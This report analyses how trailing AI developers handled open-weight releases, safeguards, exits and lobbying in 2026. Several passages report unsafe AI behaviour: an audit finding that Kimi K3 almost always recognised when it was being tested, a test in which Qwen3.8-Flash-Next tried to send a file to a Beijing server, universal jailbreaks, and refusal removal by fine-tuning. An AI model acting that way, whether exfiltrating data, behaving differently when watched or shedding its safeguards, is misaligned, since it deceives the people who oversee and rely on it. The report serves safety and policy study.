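Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, as Lambert notes in *Open Language Models* (2026), but has usually sold its largest models, the Max series, as closed products. In April 2026 it kept Qwen3.6-Max closed on the same day Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, according to AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion*. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open Max model. But in November it kept Qwen4-Max closed, as PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) explains.

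Alibaba had not caught up by then. In its own results, Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of 16 benchmarks, with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 ahead on the rest. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days earlier, so Alibaba was charging for a model that did worse on this test than one anybody could download.

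Alibaba did not explain the decision in its announcement. Income is a more likely reason than protecting the model's new architecture, because Alibaba plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models that would presumably reveal much of the same design. Alibaba runs China's leading cloud business, and Interconnected describes how the company has experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only there, to earn revenue and get customers used to the platform.

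Mistral has changed its policy on releasing weights several times without ever reaching the frontier. It published its first models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, under Apache 2.0 in late 2023, saying that it wanted to build an alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. Both were well behind GPT-4. In February 2024 it released its first large model, Mistral Large, as a closed product, although GPT-4 was still better. Later that year it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence that allowed research but not commercial use. It went back to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Lambert noted that Mistral again held back the weights at first when it announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026.

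### DeepSeek and Moonshot stayed open as they got closer

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection, and that publishing helps attract talented people. DeepSeek released its V2 and original V3 models under its own licence, which banned certain uses. It relaxed its terms just as it approached the frontier, releasing R1, the January 2025 model that came close to OpenAI's o1, under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead again within months, and that DeepSeek responded with an improved R1, also open-weight.

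Moonshot began with a closed model. The first Kimi attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve all its potential customers, and had to pause new sign-ups after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026. Other companies can serve those customers if they have the weights. Some customers would also refuse to send sensitive data to a Chinese company but would run its model on their own machines.

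Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks, although The Decoder (2026) noted that it was far behind in mathematics and hacking. Moonshot published it, but under stricter terms than it had set for Kimi K2 in July 2025 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The K2 licence required a company to display the model's name if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The K3 licence requires a company that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

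Almost every large cloud platform exceeds that limit, so Moonshot can probably claim a share of what they earn from K3. When Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. The contracts also carry a political risk. Interconnected points out that the US government could restrict a business agreement with a Chinese company more easily than a free download.

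Z.ai made a similar change. It published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but Lambert reports that the terms for GLM-5.3, released two months later, require a security review for companies above $10 billion.

According to Moonshot, its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot still released the weights, but as with K3, it first offered access only through its own services for 11 or 12 days. As their models improved, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing them but added conditions.

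### OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the models that developers hold back

OpenAI was a leading developer when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI said it wanted to serve customers who needed to run models on their own machines, and to give developers around the world an American alternative. Competition from China probably mattered too. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about releasing model weights.

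OpenAI was not trailing when it published model weights, but it kept its best model closed. Google also keeps Gemini closed and publishes the smaller Gemma models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that some major firms publish only lightweight models or ones that are no longer cutting-edge.

The table compares each developer's best released model with the best one whose weights it had published by the end of that month.

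| Date | Developer | Best released model | Best published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mistral | Mistral Large | Mixtral 8x7B |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | R1 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark Open |
| November 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
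| November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |

None of the open-weight models led the frontier when it was released, so the claim that leaders keep their best models closed is right. But it doesn't reliably predict what trailing developers do. Mistral and Alibaba withheld the weights of some models while they were behind, and Moonshot kept releasing weights as its models got closer to the frontier. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has taken the lead, so we can't know what they would do if they did.

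A developer's decision to publish a model's weights seems to depend less on its rank than on whether it can earn more by selling access directly. Alibaba can sell Qwen4-Max through its large cloud business, while Moonshot needs other companies to run Kimi. Catching up affects the decision mainly because customers will pay more for a better model. This explanation is incomplete, since Alibaba had the same cloud business in August, when it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

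### What a developer can no longer do after publishing

If someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can change them for every user the same day, or withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are published, the only safeguard left is its training to refuse dangerous requests, which users can often remove by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. They can also run it on private computers, where the developer cannot see what they are doing. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes the related objection that nobody can repair a published model's flaws centrally. The developer can release a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. UK AISI stresses that the developer permanently loses the ability to change the safeguards for every user or withdraw the model.

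Closed models can be jailbroken too. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, for every system it tested. But some systems took far more effort to break than others, and AISI saw less progress in protecting open-weight models. A determined attacker may get past the safeguards on either kind of model, but only the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice and respond.

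A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it has to find the dangers first. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version fell short of the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards.

The tests also showed that a model can trail the frontier overall but nearly match it in a dangerous subject. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so gpt-oss probably added little to what people could already download. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

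### Moonshot's and Meta's safeguards

A developer can make releasing a model's weights less dangerous by leaving harmful material out of the training data. Refusal training teaches the model not to help but leaves the knowledge in place. If the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more data, computing power and expertise than removing refusals.

According to Maier (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro became better at hacking as training progressed, although the company had not set out to produce a hacking model. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

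Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to take control by running code of its own choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how it compared with other open-weight models:

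| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. General programming skill seems to be enough for much of this work, so a developer probably could not remove the released model's remaining ability without making it worse at ordinary coding.

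Moonshot said it aimed only to keep an open-weight model from pushing the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that such skills should spread gradually and that they help defenders. Maier notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison, because Moonshot used its own test. If the figures are right, DeepSeek's rival model was already slightly more useful to attackers than K3.1 Pro, which limits how much one developer's restraint can achieve. Without the removal, however, K3.1 Pro would have been the most useful of these models to attackers.

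Stan reports that Alibaba also removed attack data from Qwen4-Max's training data. Since that model is closed, worries about open weights cannot be the only reason developers remove such data.

Meta instead gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. According to its model card, a document that describes a model and its limits, Meta did this because the open version would have to resist misuse without the safeguards of a closed service. Meta advises anyone who deploys the model to add their own safeguards. If Lambert is right about which version Meta started from, the training lowered the model's score on the Intelligence Index by about one point. The training should help against casual misuse, but it is probably easier to undo than the removal of data. Neither company has shown how well its safeguards hold up when an attacker fine-tunes the model.

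### Scrutiny, defence and independence

Open weights let outsiders study a model directly, and some safety research is impossible without them. UK AISI uses open-weight models in its work on model transparency. Researchers can also repeat each other's tests on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change a closed model at any time.

The British and American testing centres released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on about 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not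 stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed every step in one of ten attempts. This suggests that it could compromise small, poorly defended networks by itself if it already had a foothold.

The centres ran these tests before Moonshot published the weights, so the tests did not depend on publication. This is a useful example for other releases, since a warning after publication comes too late to prevent it. But nothing in the assessment obliged Moonshot to wait, and the company published on schedule.

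Later, Anzen Research audited K3's behaviour and published its logs and settings for others to check. It found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested, and that its rate of harmful behaviour varied several-fold with the configuration. Some refusals came from filters that the hosting company had added, not from K3 itself. In October the Canadian developer Cohere reported that another open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

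Weights alone reveal little about why a model behaves as it does. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases, and none included the full recipe for its training data. Researchers who observe a suspicious behaviour often can't trace it to its source.

Open weights also help defenders. A bank or hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company, and without the risk that a closed-model developer will mistake the work for an attack and block it. Moonshot gives the example of old software that is rarely reviewed for security. But attackers get the same tool at the same time, and they need to find only one unfixed flaw. The benefit to defenders therefore depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find.

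Open weights also reduce customers' dependence on a few companies, which was Zuckerberg's main argument in August. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by tokens, were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of them. Customers who avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore come to depend on a few Chinese companies for improvements. Most customers also can't run the largest models themselves and still have to rent access from a cloud company. The files for Kimi K3, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes.

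### Would the race end if everyone published?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan argues that developers would have no reason to race if they all published their findings at once. In Gan's model, three developers divide their computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. More capable AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger. A catastrophe caused by one developer ruins all three.

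Gan asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a developer would accept it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. If a common rule sets one pace for everyone, the industry accepts the delay if it removes at least r, the rate at which developers discount future income each month. A developer in a race accepts it only if it removes at least

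N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values of 3 for N, 0.25% for r, 0.075 for κ and 0.5 for π, the result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule.

Immediate publication removes both reasons for the difference. Rivals receive each discovery at the same time, so no developer can get ahead and the second term disappears. The first term falls from N × r to r. In a race, a developer gets the full benefit of its own earlier finish but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. When all findings are public, its research brings everyone's finish forward by only a third as much, so the benefit also falls to a third. The developers then choose the pace they would choose under a common rule.

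In Gan's main example, the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to produce that result. With these inputs, the model gives a period of 69 months and a 6% chance of catastrophe under either a common rule or ideal publication. If the race would otherwise last 36 months, the period would lengthen to 84 months. The figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

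The result also depends on safety research producing new knowledge during the extra time. Otherwise, delay would only prolong the danger, and the developers would not slow down even under a common rule.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal. First, developers publish after a delay, which preserves part of their head start. This delay is longer than Moonshot's 12 days, since the research behind a model is already months old at launch. Second, developers keep some research private, as Meta did with Muse Wonder and Alibaba with Qwen4-Max. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

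In 2026, the companies that publish most are behind the frontier. The leaders can use what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish while keeping their own discoveries secret, so they can still win by moving faster. Rivals also learn little from published weights about a developer's failed experiments or its plans for the next model.

Gan's model covers the danger that AI will escape human control, but not misuse. Full and immediate publication might slow the race, but it would also give criminals each new capability as soon as anyone had it.

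## Leaving the race through specialisation, merger or sale

A trailing developer leaves the race when it stops trying to train general models that match the best ones, but it can stay in business. It may specialise in serving one industry, language or government, or pay to use the leader's model in its products instead of building its own. A stronger company may also absorb it by hiring its staff and licensing its technology.

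A developer has left the race when it no longer trains general models that it hopes will compete with the leader's. A new owner or a narrower set of customers doesn't by itself show that this has happened. Two companies may merge because neither can afford to keep up alone, and a developer may sell only to businesses while still training the largest models it can pay for.

### Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Mistral

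The German company Aleph Alpha is a clear case of leaving the race. It released its first large language model, Luminous, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and politicians soon presented the company as Germany's answer to OpenAI. In late 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding. *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) explains that only €110 million of this was equity. A foundation linked to the retailer Schwarz Group gave €300 million as a ten-year research grant, and the rest was revenue that investors guaranteed.

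Less than a year later, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to outperform OpenAI and Meta. Its new main product, PhariaAI, was software that helps companies and public authorities use AI models from any developer. The company's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, told Bergen that having a European language model "doesn't justify the investment". Heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* reports that Andrulis said in November 2024 that the company could not compete with OpenAI on spending.

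Aleph Alpha had other problems besides the cost of computing. People close to the company blamed slow decisions, and sales for 2023 were just under €1 million against a forecast of €5.9 million. The company was far behind, short of money and unlikely to earn much by catching up. The theory of discouragement predicts that a competitor will quit under these conditions.

Specialising brought Aleph Alpha customers. By September 2024 its annual recurring revenue was around €20 million, nearly all from Germany, and it later reported multi-year contracts with the Federal Employment Agency and the armed forces' IT provider. The company grew but still lost its independence. Andrulis had to step down as chief executive in October 2025. According to Eurofound, an EU agency, the company planned in January 2026 to cut 50 of its 350 jobs.

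In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy the German company Aleph Alpha. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Aleph Alpha's shareholders would receive about 10% of the combined company. At the reported valuation of $20 billion, that share would be worth about $2 billion on paper. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* names Aleph Alpha's government contracts as a major attraction for Cohere. By November, Cohere was listing the purchase as completed.

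Cohere is harder to classify. It chose business customers early and gave up the chance to build a popular chatbot, but *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion* (Goldman, 2024) still counted it among OpenAI's main competitors in the race to build the most capable language models. It now sells general models alongside tools for search, translation and office work. Its revenue reached $240 million in 2025, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026).

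*'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere's annual recurring revenue rose more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. In October, the company completed the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion). The Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion, and Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030.

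Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* describes the money as support for building frontier models. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach said yes when an interviewer asked whether the combined company could rival OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere has therefore narrowed its customer base without leaving the race, but it is a long way behind. In October its models ranked below Mistral Large 4, which scored less than half as high as the best models.

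Mistral has given up even less, and still trains large general models and publishes the weights of many of them. But like Cohere, it increasingly sells "sovereign AI". Fortune (2026) describes this as an effort by countries to develop alternatives to American and Chinese technology, with local companies, local infrastructure and control over data. According to Soltys, Mistral announced in September 2026 that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion.

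Some customers will accept a weaker model if it keeps their data under their own country's laws. Their money, and governments that value having a domestic developer for its own sake, give a developer far behind the frontier a reason to keep training. High valuations are weaker evidence that these companies will last, because they partly reflect political support that a new government could withdraw.

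### Chinese developers that stopped training large models

In January 2025 Kai-Fu Lee said that 01.AI, the Chinese start-up he founded in 2023, would stop training very large models and concentrate on smaller ones and on applications. The company set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, and many of the people who had trained its large models reportedly moved to Alibaba. In March it launched a business platform that ran models from its rival DeepSeek.

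Baichuan turned to medicine. It cut staff who worked on products for banks, and in August 2025 it released Baichuan-M2, a medical model built by further training one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. It released a stronger successor, M3, in January 2026. That month, Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, said the company had almost 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) left and hoped to start the process of going public in 2027.

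Both companies had given up the most expensive stage of training but kept access to good models, because DeepSeek and Alibaba published theirs. It is less clear whether they chose well. Z.ai and MiniMax, which stayed in the race, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year before Baichuan hoped to start its own listing, but they may have been stronger companies to begin with.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

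In 2024 three American start-ups stopped trying to build leading models after large technology companies hired their founders. In broadly similar deals, the larger company paid for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology and offered jobs to the people it wanted. The start-up used most of the money to repay its investors and carried on as a smaller business.

| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported payment | Who moved | What the start-up did next |
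|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | Sold AI tools to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive, other founders and part of the team | Kept working on software agents for offices |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Ran its chatbot service, partly on other developers' models |

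A deal of this kind is quicker than buying the whole company, leaves the start-up's debts and legal problems behind, and may avoid a merger review. In September 2024, however, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, because the team and its know-how had moved together. The regulator then cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

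Inflection's difficulty was commercial rather than technical. Less than two weeks before the deal, it had released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. But far fewer people used its chatbot, Pi, than ChatGPT, and it had no obvious way to pay for the next model. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money.

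The people who moved kept building general AI. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, took charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, which released its own language model in August 2025 and set up a "superintelligence" team that November. Adept's David Luan led an Amazon laboratory in San Francisco that built Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser. Character.AI's Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, became a technical leader of Google's Gemini.

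The computing power is harder to trace because these start-ups rented most of it. Inflection had been planning a cluster of 22,000 advanced Nvidia chips with the cloud company CoreWeave, and Character.AI rented from Google. When a customer stops training large models, the cloud company can rent the same chips to someone else, possibly a leading developer. The researchers gained access to their new employers' much larger supply of computing power.

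None of the three buyers led the field at the time. OpenAI was widely seen as ahead of Google, Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models, and Amazon trailed all three. The start-ups used these deals to leave the race, while the buyers were trying to catch up. The buyers' advantage may be temporary, since researchers can leave again. In August 2026 Axios reported an exodus of senior AI staff from Google, including its chief scientist.

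### Apple and Google's Gemini

In June 2024 Apple promised a much more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, and in March 2025 it admitted that the new version would be late. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would build the next generation of its own models on Gemini. Apple said Google's technology was the most capable foundation available. Bloomberg had earlier put the price at about $1 billion a year.

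Basing its models on Google's Gemini was cheap for Apple. Google's parent company spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, largely on servers and data centres, while Apple's capital investment totalled about $13 billion. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it needs a model good enough to keep people buying iPhones and gains little from having the best one. It also kept some control, because the Gemini-based models run on Apple's devices and servers rather than Google's.

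A customer like Apple depends on its supplier, which can be a problem when the supplier is also a competitor. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its Claude models. If Google similarly restricted Apple's access, Apple could turn to OpenAI or Anthropic, but only while several developers remain near the frontier.

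Buying from the leader is also easy to reverse. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models and then hired Inflection's team to develop its own. Apple did not announce that it would stop training models, so it may be using Google's only until its own are good enough.

### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, stayed in the race after being sold. It had been spending heavily on data centres and earning little when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it with shares in February 2026. In June, SpaceX raised $75 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*.

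Days later, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor. SpaceX would pay entirely in shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). Bonifacic (2026), in *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, reports that the aim was to strengthen xAI's capabilities. The purchase was complete by mid-August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

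Each of the three supplied something the others lacked. SpaceX had money and its own data, xAI had large data centres and a team that trained frontier-scale models, and Cursor had programmers who used its product every day. Data on which suggestions those programmers accept or correct is useful for training a coding model. Cursor had relied heavily on models from companies such as Anthropic, whose Claude Code competed with it directly, so joining SpaceX also offered it a way to end that dependence.

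The combined company moved closer to the frontier. Axios reported in August that its Grok 4.6 model scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But SpaceX released Grok 4.6 at about the time the Cursor purchase closed, so owning Cursor can have contributed little to that result. Money and computing power are more likely causes. Musk predicted that the next version, Grok 4.7, would beat every existing model, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still held the top places in the autumn.

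### When an exit makes the race safer

When a developer leaves the race, the remaining competitors should feel less pressure to cut safety, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, unless they use its resources to develop AI faster. In AI, the departing developer's people and chips usually go to another developer, and the effect on risk depends on which one receives them.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate this. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6, each knows the others' capabilities, and enmity is 0.5. The chance of disaster then depends only on the gap between the top two, and equals 1 − (gap / enmity). Suppose also that the weakest developer's staff would add 0.1 to the capability of whichever company hired them.

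| What happens to the weakest developer | Gap between the top two | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the race | 0.2 | 60% |
| It specialises and keeps its staff | 0.2 | 60% |
| The leader hires its staff | 0.3 | 40% |
| The second-placed developer hires its staff | 0.1 | 80% |

The table's numbers are invented, but the staff-and-licence deals of 2024 resemble the last row more than the row above it, because the buyers were trying to catch up. Google later took the lead, and by December 2026 Amazon had the best American open-weight model, though many other things contributed to both results. The deals moved ambitious researchers to companies that could afford to race for much longer than a start-up could, so they probably did little to reduce competitive pressure among the leading developers.

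Specialisation by a distant follower has no effect in this example, which seems about right for Aleph Alpha. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was likely to shorten its safety tests because of a company with €20 million in revenue. An exit by Meta or SpaceX would matter more, but neither shows any sign of leaving. SpaceX's purchases instead put more money and computing power behind a developer with a poor safety record.

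When a company buys a model from the leader instead of building its own, it removes a potential competitor and avoids adding another frontier model with its own untested faults. The payments help fund the leader's research, although $1 billion a year is small compared with Google's spending. A larger concern is that one supplier's mistakes reach more people. A serious hidden flaw in Gemini, for example, could now affect iPhone users as well as Google's own customers.

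Exits also concentrate power. Dina reports that when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced the country's investment in Cohere, he complained that the most powerful AI systems belong to very few companies in very few countries. If the danger is that a small group could use AI to dominate everyone else, a weaker developer in Toronto or Paris provides some protection, even if it adds slightly to competition. That protection is limited while its models are so far behind. Many of these developers also still depend on American chips, and Nvidia is one of Cohere's investors.

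A company that leaves the general race can still build something dangerous in its chosen field. Baichuan's medical advice could harm individual patients but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The risk is greater in cyber security. In November 2026, Cohere completed its purchase of AISLE, whose systems find and repair software flaws without human direction. AISLE had shown that a small specialist can do this very well by finding all 12 of the flaws fixed in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

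AISLE works for defenders, but finding a flaw is also the first step in an attack. One of its founders, Stanislav Fort, joined the team that trains Cohere's main models, so the models Cohere sells for general use may gain some of this skill. Cohere would then be far behind the frontier in overall capability but much closer to it in one of the most dangerous subjects.

Military and government customers raise a related problem. Cohere offers to run its models inside a customer's data centre, including on networks not connected to the internet. Customers pay for this because nobody outside can see their data, but that also means the developer can't watch for misuse. The risk is smaller than with open weights, since the developer knows who the customer is and can refuse to sell. Still, this arrangement leaves the customer responsible for noticing misuse by its own staff.

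Specialists also attract less scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in July 2026, and Cohere was not among them. Outside testers have good reason to focus on the most capable general models, but if they ranked companies only by general capability, they would miss one that had fallen behind overall while its models had moved ahead at hacking.

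## Lobbying, lawsuits and calls to slow down

A trailing developer that keeps competing can also try to improve its position through politics and the courts. It can ask a government for a subsidy, a public contract or an exemption to make its own work cheaper. It can also try to raise its rivals' costs by suing them or backing rules that mostly affect them.

### Two political aims

Economists call the second aim raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 article of that name by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. They pointed out that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided its rivals' costs rise more. If a rule adds $1 to a company's cost per unit and $3 to its rival's, and the market price rises by $2, the company earns $1 more on each unit it sells. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the company to lose money first, and it works even if the rival stays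 in business.

In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant company burdens smaller ones. In a well-known example from the American coal industry, a small mine operator accused large, mechanised companies of agreeing with the miners' union on high wages across the industry. Small mines used more labour per ton, so high wages hurt them more. The theory therefore applies to leaders at least as well as to followers.

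A trailing developer that wants to lower its own costs would probably ask for lighter rules or public money, and would not mind much if the leaders got the same relief. One that wants to raise its rivals' costs would probably ask for strict rules that apply only to developers larger or more capable than itself, or for a court order against a particular competitor. One request can serve both aims, and a company may sincerely believe that its request is also good for the public. The timing of a request alone cannot show which motive a company has, but its content provides some evidence.

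### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's trailing developers, opposed adding these duties.

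Later that month, more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, helped organise it. In November, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, published a statement comparing general models to programming languages. He argued that governments ban malicious software but not the language it is written in, so the law should cover the products that companies build with a model. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha also wanted to regulate uses rather than the technology.

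The French, German and Italian governments took up this position and proposed codes of conduct for model developers, initially without penalties. The codes would have relieved OpenAI and Google as well, so the proposal fits the aim of lowering European developers' own costs. According to Reuters, the three governments also rejected binding only the largest developers, which were mostly American, because they feared that customers would trust smaller European companies less if those companies were exempt. A government trying to raise American rivals' costs would have welcomed the exemption.

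The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted duties placed on model developers because its members would otherwise be responsible for faults in models they had not built.

Leading companies sometimes ask for lighter rules too. In June 2023, TIME published a document in which OpenAI, then the leader, had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

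Under the December 2023 compromise, all developers of general-purpose models have to document their work, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test for dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, far more than Mistral had used for its first model.

In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been lobbying on behalf of a large American company. The timing alone does not show that it had, since Mistral would have benefited from lighter rules with or without Microsoft.

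In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the EU AI Act. Yet Mistral agreed that month to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral and Meta were both behind the frontier, so being behind cannot explain why one agreed to sign and the other refused.

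### Zuckerberg's campaign for open-weight models

On 10 August 2026, the day Meta released its small open-weight model Muse Glimmer, Mark Zuckerberg called on the United States to lower its barriers to open models. Chinese developers led in open models at the time. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he argued American companies could not lead unless the country rethought its policies.

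This too is a request for lower costs. Lower barriers would have helped Amazon, Nvidia and any other American company that publishes weights. Cheap open-weight models can reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic are able to charge, but that is ordinary price competition and does not make the leaders' work more expensive.

Zuckerberg's stated reason, competition with China, is consistent with Meta's commercial interest. Meta was spending heavily to catch up, and restrictions on open weights would have taken away one of its ways of competing with closed models.

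### Musk's letter and lawsuit

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. A Nevada company filing shows that he had incorporated X.AI on 9 March, although he did not announce the company until July.

The letter's content fits the aim of raising rivals' costs better than Mistral's requests do. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, and no other company had a public model as capable. A pause would have stopped OpenAI while leaving a new company free to reach GPT-4's level.

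But Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and in 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research. Thousands of other people signed the letter calling for a pause, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had no competing company to protect. When Musk launched xAI, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think it was realistic. Someone with that view could sincerely support a pause and start a lab in the same month. It is not clear from the letter how much Musk was motivated by safety and how much by competition.

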